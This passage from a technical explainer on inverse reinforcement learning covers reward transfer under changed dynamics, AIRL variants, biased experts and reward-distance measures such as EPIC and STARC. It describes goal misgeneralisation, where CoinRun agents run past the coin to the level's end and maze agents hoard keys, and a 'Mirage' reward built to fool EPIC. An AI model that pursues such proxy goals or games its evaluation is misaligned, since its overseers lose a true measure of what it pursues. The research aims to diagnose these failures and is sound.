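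Another way SAC might distort the reward is by adding a second entropy bonus. Zhang and Zhou train the policy on log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π, where f is the function in the discriminator, so this reward already contains one. In the three-state world, if SAC's own bonus has weight 1, the learner ends up picking a with probability 0.765 instead of 0.858, and g is 2.62 higher at A than at B instead of 2 higher. An agent with this reward would still go the right way after the roads are swapped, so counting the bonus twice can't by itself explain a complete failure to transfer.

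In the later of the two papers, Zhang and colleagues make the same recommendation but explain it differently, blaming the training variance of off-policy methods. An off-policy method learns from stored steps taken by older policies, so it has to correct for the mismatch with the current policy, for example by weighting each step by how much more likely the current policy is to take it than the older one was. In their view, errors from this mismatch make the recovered reward unreliable, and an on-policy method avoids them. They report that using PPO in the source environment and SAC in the new one improves transfer considerably.

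This explanation is more plausible, and it is compatible with Fu and colleagues' method, which used old steps to give the discriminator extra examples of bad behaviour, and not to update the policy. But off-policy learning doesn't always prevent transfer. Zhang and colleagues cite off-policy inverse reinforcement learning (OPIRL), a 2022 method based on AIRL, as more data-efficient and able to generalise to unseen environments. How a method reuses old steps may matter more than whether it reuses them.

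### Other ways to change the recipe

Zhang and colleagues also describe several alternatives to AIRL. One, from 2019, adds a term based on empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent has over its future states. Its designers report that the learned rewards transfer to environments with different structure or dynamics. Receding-horizon IRL (2022) learns a cost that depends only on the state and is meant for large, noisy systems, including those with noisy demonstrations.

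Behavioural-cloning IRL (2023) adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the expert's actions more closely, whereas maximum-entropy methods raise the reward around the demonstrations. This makes the reward's usefulness for training part of the objective rather than something to check afterwards. The ambiguity about shaping remains, because every reward compatible with the expert's behaviour would meet this criterion in the training environment.

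The dynamics-agnostic discriminator ensemble (DARL) of 2022 is designed to avoid the restriction to state-only rewards. It calculates the reward from an internal representation of states and actions, which is trained to carry as little information about the dynamics as possible. It also combines discriminators from different stages of training to make the reward depend less on the learner's latest policy. This addresses the same forgetting that Fu and colleagues tried to reduce by keeping old steps. But in a single deterministic world, a reward for choosing action a and a reward for reaching state A still fit the expert's behaviour equally well, so the choice between them has to come from the representation.

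### Using a doubtful reward as a hint

A learned reward can also help when no one is sure it is right. Ni and colleagues tested this in an empty square room, six units wide, where an agent had 30 steps to get from one corner to a tiny goal in the opposite corner. Reaching that goal gave a reward of 1, while two easier goals in the other corners gave 0.1 each. SAC on its own always converged on one of the easier goals.

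They first used f-IRL to learn a reward that makes an agent spread its time evenly over the room. This reward was higher further from the starting corner. They then used it as a potential, adding

w[γr_prior(s') − r_prior(s)]

to the true reward, where r_prior is the learned reward and w its weight. With this addition, the agent found the main goal over a wide range of settings.

Such a bonus would be harmless in an endless task, however wrong the learned reward was, but these episodes ended after 30 steps. Unless the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the agent keeps a bonus for finishing far from its starting point. The goal was in the furthest corner, so some of the improvement may come from a bonus that happened to reward moving toward it.

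Used like this, the learned reward only has to guide exploration, and the true reward corrects its errors. The method therefore doesn't help when demonstrations are the only source of information about the goal.

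## Changed dynamics as a test of whether the goal was learned

When there is no true reward to fall back on, someone has to decide whether to trust the learned one. Fu and colleagues decided by transfer, and concluded that AIRL's state-only reward was disentangled because new agents trained on it coped with the moved wall and the disabled legs. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A goal concerns outcomes, such as being at the bakery, and not the actions that bring them about.
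2. When the dynamics change, the same actions lead to different outcomes.
3. A reward that only scores the demonstrated actions will then lead a new agent to the wrong outcomes.
4. So if an agent trained on the learned reward still reaches the right outcomes, the reward probably describes the goal.

The first step has exceptions, such as the driver who enjoys the detour. These don't matter in a simulation, because the researchers know the true reward and score the new agent by it. A reward for the turn would count as correct for this driver. With a real driver, nobody can score the test without already knowing whether he wanted bread, which is what the inference was supposed to find out.

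The second and third steps depend on which dynamics change and on whether the old actions still happen to work. The fourth is probabilistic, because a pass is evidence of a disentangled reward only if disentangled rewards pass more often than entangled ones. Suppose a researcher initially considers the two kinds equally likely, and disentangled rewards pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the reward is disentangled from 50 to only 60 per cent if entangled rewards pass 60 per cent of the time, but to 95 per cent if they pass 5 per cent of the time.

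### Changes that leave the old actions good

In the three-state world, the reward of 1.8 for choosing a passes the test on the windy roads. On the slippery roads, its loss is too small for an experiment with a few random seeds to detect, so only the swapped roads are a useful test of this reward.

Experiments on simulated robots often change the physics by random amounts, and it is hard to predict how much such a change should matter. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, added noise to the robots' body mass, joint range and control range and to the friction of the ground, then trained new agents on each learned reward. With perturbed body mass, agents trained on AIRL's ordinary reward for the ant averaged 581, against 3,168 for the expert. A smoother version of the reward reached 1,194, and the paper's own method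 did better still on most tasks. The comparison shows which rewards are better to train on, but it doesn't show how well the old gait would have worked on a somewhat heavier or lighter robot, because the listed baselines are all learned rewards and don't include a copied policy.

A good test uses dynamics under which the rewards that fit the expert lead to policies with very different true returns. In a small world, a researcher can calculate these policies and choose the dynamics accordingly. Even then, one test exposes only the errors that matter under its dynamics. For example, the rewards of −10, +10 and +8 pass when the roads are swapped but fail when action b lets the agent stay in B.

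*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples that suggest how to change the dynamics. In the first, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and looks perfectly aligned until A becomes unreachable. It then goes to C, the worst of the three. Removing the expert's favourite option therefore tests the rest of the ranking, which the demonstrations never revealed.

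The second example is a grid of nine cells with two rewards, one of which includes a cliff with a penalty of 4. If every move works as intended, both rewards have the same best route, along the middle row. If the agent may slip, the best route for the reward with the cliff is along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but stays clear of the edge. A little noise is therefore enough to distinguish the rewards here, whereas it was almost useless in the three-state world.

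In larger environments, nobody can list all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. A practical substitute is to test a reward known to be entangled and check that it fails under the new dynamics. Fu and colleagues did this with the version of AIRL whose reward could depend on actions, and that reward failed in both of their transfer tasks.

The test also needs two baselines to interpret AIRL's score on the disabled ant. The first is the copied policy, which shows what an agent can score without knowing the goal. If it does well, the change in dynamics was too mild to test the learned reward. The second is an agent trained on the true reward in the new world, which shows what the reinforcement learning method can achieve there. If that agent does badly, the task is too hard to use for evaluating the learned reward.

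### When failure is misleading

The same arithmetic applies to failures. With the figures above, where an entangled reward passes 5 per cent of the time and a disentangled one 90 per cent, the probability that a reward is disentangled after it fails is about 10 per cent. If the new task is so hard that even a disentangled reward passes only half the time, that probability is 34 per cent.

Gleave and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with a control that explains some failures. They trained new agents in the original maze as well as the changed one. They tested AIRL and two methods that use more direct information about the reward, one that fits a network to reward labels and one that learns from comparisons between trajectories. The table gives average true returns over nine training runs, along with the return of the policy that AIRL trains while it learns the reward.

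| Reward | Policy trained alongside it | New agent, original maze | New agent, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The state-only reward that had transferred almost perfectly in 2017 failed badly in the changed maze. New agents trained on it did even worse in the original maze, so the moved wall can't be the main cause. The reward is wrong rather than entangled, though a researcher who saw only the results from the changed maze would probably call it entangled. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards are reasonable for the steps its own policy takes but wrong for the other steps a beginner takes.

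The table also shows that, in the changed maze, agents trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored better than agents trained on the true reward, so the true-reward score isn't an upper limit. Chance may explain this, or the learned reward may have been easier to optimise. A score after retraining reflects both the reward and how well the learner optimises it.

A researcher can partly distinguish a flawed learned reward from poor optimisation by using the learned reward to score both the agent trained on it and a policy trained on the true reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher, the agent has failed to optimise the learned reward. If the agent earns more of the learned reward but less of the true one, the problem is in the learned reward.

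### The coin at the end of the level

Changing the roads does not expose every wrong goal. Suppose the driver always goes to the corner where the bakery stands. He may want bread, or he may like the corner. Both are rewards for being in a place, and both lead him to the same corner however the roads change. We would have to move the bakery to tell them apart.

| The learned reward pays for | New roads, same bakery | Same roads, bakery moves |
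|---|---|---|
| Being at the bakery | Right | Right |
| Being at the corner | Right | Wrong |
| The turn that leads to the bakery on the old map | Wrong | Right |
| Turning left at the lights | Wrong | Wrong |

The tests in the two columns catch different mistakes, so a reward can pass either one and fail the other. Changing the roads tests whether the reward depends on the old dynamics, while moving the bakery tests whether it picks out the right feature of the state.

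Learners have picked the wrong feature in reinforcement learning experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it learned from.

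These agents trained on the correct reward. Someone inferring a reward from an expert's play has even less information, because the expert's runs to the right don't show which feature earned the points. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are the same function on every state where the coin lies at the end, so no change in gravity, jumping or speed can distinguish them while the coin stays there. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state doesn't help, because both rewards already do.

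Skalse and Abate show that a learned reward transfers to any new distribution of starting states, assuming the observer knows the expert's policy in every state. Placing the coin elsewhere is such a change, since its position is part of the starting state and no action in the game moves it. But the assumption fails here because the expert never played a level with the coin elsewhere, so the observer doesn't know its policy in those states.

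Langosco and colleagues relate the problem to a distinction that Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh drew for IRL. Some rewards, such as a reward and its double, rank policies the same way in every situation, so no experiment could distinguish them. Others agree only in the situations the observer has seen, so observing new situations could separate them. Entangled rewards and rewards for the wrong feature are both of the second kind, but they call for different experiments.

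A little variation in the coin's position during training helped a lot. When 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In a maze where a mouse had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner, spreading the cheese over a larger region helped less, and the mouse still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

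These tests need a baseline too, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin.

In another maze, where position did not predict the goal, agents learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, they went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. It is unclear whether this was a mistake, because the training reward did not specify which feature mattered. If the designers cared about colour, the agents chose correctly.

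In another experiment, agents mistook a means for an end. They earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

A wrong goal and incompetence can produce the same low score. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues use an agent's path to estimate the probability that it is pursuing one of a list of possible goals rather than following some arbitrary rule. In a small grid, this probability was above 99.9 per cent for an agent that reliably went to the wrong cell and 7 per cent for one that got stuck. The calculation requires a list of plausible goals with a probability for each, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

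Testing an agent's behaviour doesn't test everything it has learned. The CoinRun agents had a critic, a network that estimates how good each situation is and guides the policy's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agents ran straight through it in all 114 trials and kept going right. The policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin. AIRL also trains a policy and a reward together, and in the maze its policy did well while its reward failed, so evidence about one isn't evidence about the other.

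Demonstrations can also create misleading features. Ovinnikov and colleagues had three groups of experts cross a grid to the same goal by different paths, with most of the demonstrations coming from one group. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to these demonstrations and recovered a reward that partly failed to describe the task. They addressed this by keeping the groups separate and penalising features whose average totals under the learned reward differ from those of any one group. The resulting reward accounted for the different paths. This method works to the extent that the groups differ, so it would not remove a habit that all the experts share.

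### Experts who are biased or mistaken

Fu and colleagues trained their experts on the true reward in the same simulator that the learner used, so the experts' behavior reflected no false beliefs about the dynamics and no biases beyond those of the training method. Successful transfer from these experts is therefore not evidence that a reward learned from human demonstrations would also transfer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that human demonstrations differ observably from synthetic ones.

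Suppose the expert in the three-state world prefers A but wrongly believes that a leads to B and b leads to A. The expert picks b 86 per cent of the time and keeps arriving in B. An observer who assumes that the expert knows the roads, and that the reward depends only on the state, infers a reward of −1 for A and +1 for B. This reward transfers to new road maps as well as the true one does, but because it was inferred from the expert's mistake, an agent with this reward heads for B on every map.

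A test scored by the true reward would detect this. But outside simulations, researchers may have to compare the new agent with the same expert in the new environment. If the expert misreads the new map in the same way, both end up in B and the learned reward passes the test.

In 2018, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine addressed the case where the expert has mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. They assume that actions that look poor are good under the dynamics the expert believes in. They estimate those believed dynamics from tasks with a known reward, then use them to infer the expert's reward in other tasks. In the three-state world, the observer could first ask the expert to pursue a reward of +1 in A and −1 in B. The expert picks b 86 per cent of the time, which shows that the expert thinks b leads to A. If the observer interprets the expert's later choices using that belief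 instead of the true dynamics, the inferred difference between A and B is 2, which is correct. The method works only if the reward in the first tasks is really known and the expert's beliefs stay the same across tasks.

In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility theorems about learning the reward and the expert's errors together from behaviour alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* summarises them as showing that a learner preferring the simplest combined explanation will always face degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but get the reward badly wrong.

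The three-state world shows how bad such a solution can be. An expert who wants A and usually chooses well behaves exactly like an expert who wants B and usually chooses badly. The second expert's reward is the first's with the sign reversed, and the second expert minimises it instead of maximising it. The two therefore behave identically under any dynamics, so observing the expert under changed dynamics can't tell them apart. But an agent that competently pursues the second expert's reward will go to B.

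The observer can rule out the reversed expert by adding the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want, but this leaves less extreme cases open. For example, a driver might take a detour because they like it or because they wrongly think it is quicker, and both explanations seem plausible. Telling the driver the true travel times would distinguish between them, but this experiment works by changing the driver's beliefs and leaves the roads the same.

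Other researchers have responded by building better models of human error. Some account for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to the immediate future, and others for attitudes to risk. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of human behaviour from data before learning the reward, and found significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues reported in 2021 that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves. This empirical finding suggests that an approximately correct model may be enough, but does not guarantee it.

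Skalse and Abate ask which mistakes in an observer's model of an expert are harmless. The observer's model f maps a reward to a policy, and g describes how the expert really behaves. They call f robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent for the observer's purpose, for example because they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f would identify the reward up to this equivalence if it were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g produces.

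They prove that a mistake is harmless exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)), where t changes the reward only in ways that don't matter. Getting the temperature wrong is harmless, for example, because it only rescales the inferred rewards and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The expert with the reversed road map behaves like one whose rewards for A and B are swapped, which changes the ranking.

If the purpose is to get the right policy under all dynamics, the definition requires the observer's model to identify the reward well enough for transfer even when that model is correct. Observing one expert in one environment isn't enough for this when rewards are unrestricted. Robustness in the training environment therefore doesn't imply robustness after transfer.

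### Comparing rewards without training an agent

Retraining takes a lot of compute and doesn't separate the quality of the reward from the skill of the learner. When the true reward is known, researchers can instead measure how far the learned reward is from it, using a distance that shaping and rescaling don't change.

Gleave and colleagues proposed such a measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

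C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

A is a random action, and S and S' are independently drawn random states. The terms in the brackets cancel any shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) added to R, so all shaped versions of a reward have the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards' standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

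EPIC samples states independently, so it evaluates the reward on impossible transitions as well. This is deliberate, because those transitions may become possible if the dynamics change. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this is a problem when the reward is a neural network. A household robot never teleports across the room in training, so the learned reward for doing so is arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) works like EPIC, except that it uses a model of the dynamics to sample next states that are at least nearly possible.

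Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also use the dynamics. One version picks any fixed policy π and standardises the reward as

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

where S' follows the dynamics after action a in s, and V^π is the value of π under R. Dividing the result by its length removes the scale. STARC distances ignore shaping, scaling and S'-redistribution, and these three changes together are exactly the ones that leave the ranking of all policies in that world intact.

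The three-state world shows how the distances differ. The table compares two entangled rewards with the true one, weighting all states and actions equally and using only trips that the roads allow. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the standardised rewards.

| Distance | 1.8 for choosing a, original roads | 1.8 for choosing a, swapped roads | True reward plus 1,000 for going from A to B, original roads |
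|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| DARD | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| STARC | 0 | 1 | 0 |

DARD and STARC give a distance of 0 to both entangled rewards on the original roads. This is correct for those roads but useless for predicting what happens on new ones. To predict transfer, a researcher has to calculate the distances with the new dynamics, which reveals that the first reward is the exact opposite of the true one. Wulfe and colleagues say they designed DARD for environments where the dynamics are unlikely to change much.

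EPIC includes impossible trips, so its distance reflects the reward of 1,000 for the missing road before anyone builds that road. If the reward is a neural network, though, this may be a false alarm about a road that nobody will ever build. The distance also depends on which transitions enter the correlation. If all 18 combinations of state, action and next state count equally, the distance for the first reward is 0.71 whichever roads exist, which is the distance between two uncorrelated rewards.

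That value also matters for interpreting STARC distances. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, so half the straight-line distance between them is again about 0.71. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead puts unrelated rewards at about 0.5, and says that almost all pairs of rewards are unrelated in this sense.

Rescaling a reward does not change any of these distances, although it does change how an entropy-regularised agent behaves. On the slippery roads, the reward for choosing *a* has a STARC distance of 0 from the true reward, because both rank all policies in the same order by ordinary return. But the reward for choosing *a* makes an entropy-regularised agent pick *a* too often.

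Gleave and colleagues prove that EPIC limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, even under dynamics nobody has seen. The loss is at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ the size of the true reward, and K measures how much more often the optimal policies make some transition than the chosen set contains it. In the three-state world with all transitions weighted equally, K can be as large as 18. The bound then falls below the largest possible loss, 9.5 for an agent without the entropy bonus, only if the distance is less than about 0.004.

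Skalse and colleagues criticise this bound because it covers only optimal policies, which trained agents rarely reach. They prove that STARC distances limit the worst-case loss for all pairs of policies, and that a large distance guarantees that a large loss is possible. They also show that EPIC provides neither guarantee under their measure of loss. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, since in some environments actions make no difference. STARC distances avoid this problem because each is defined for one particular environment, so they must be recalculated when the dynamics change.

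In practice, EPIC did much better than its bound guarantees. In the maze experiment, using transitions from a mixture of random and expert behaviour, the distance from the true reward was 0.03 for the reward learned from labels, 0.06 for the one learned from comparisons, and 0.40 and 0.89 for AIRL's two rewards. Only the rewards learned from labels and comparisons worked in the changed maze. Distance was less informative within each pair, as the reward from comparisons was further from the true reward than the one from labels but gave a better return. The experiment covered only a handful of rewards and one type of maze, so it supports using EPIC to spot bad rewards more than to forecast exact losses.

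Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to defeat the method. Their "Mirage" reward equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on transitions from random behaviour, lower than that of either successful learned reward. Yet agents trained on it scored −29.1 in the changed maze, as bad as any in the experiment. Adding expert behaviour to the transitions raised the distance to 0.40, because the expert went round the wall and the random moves then came near the spot.

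Wulfe and colleagues report that, for learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC in a multi-agent navigation task and a robot arm task. Skalse and colleagues report that STARC distances can follow worst-case loss much more closely than DARD or EPIC. Both results support using the dynamics when they are known, but they don't help someone who doesn't yet know where the agent will have to work.

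A distance between rewards also detects only differences that show up in the transitions used to compute it. If every CoinRun level in the data has the coin at the right-hand end, a reward for reaching the end has a distance of zero from a reward for reaching the coin. Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another in that case, arguing that a result several methods reach is more likely to be correct. That is reasonable if the methods use different data, but rewards learned from the same levels could all reward reaching the end wall instead of the coin.
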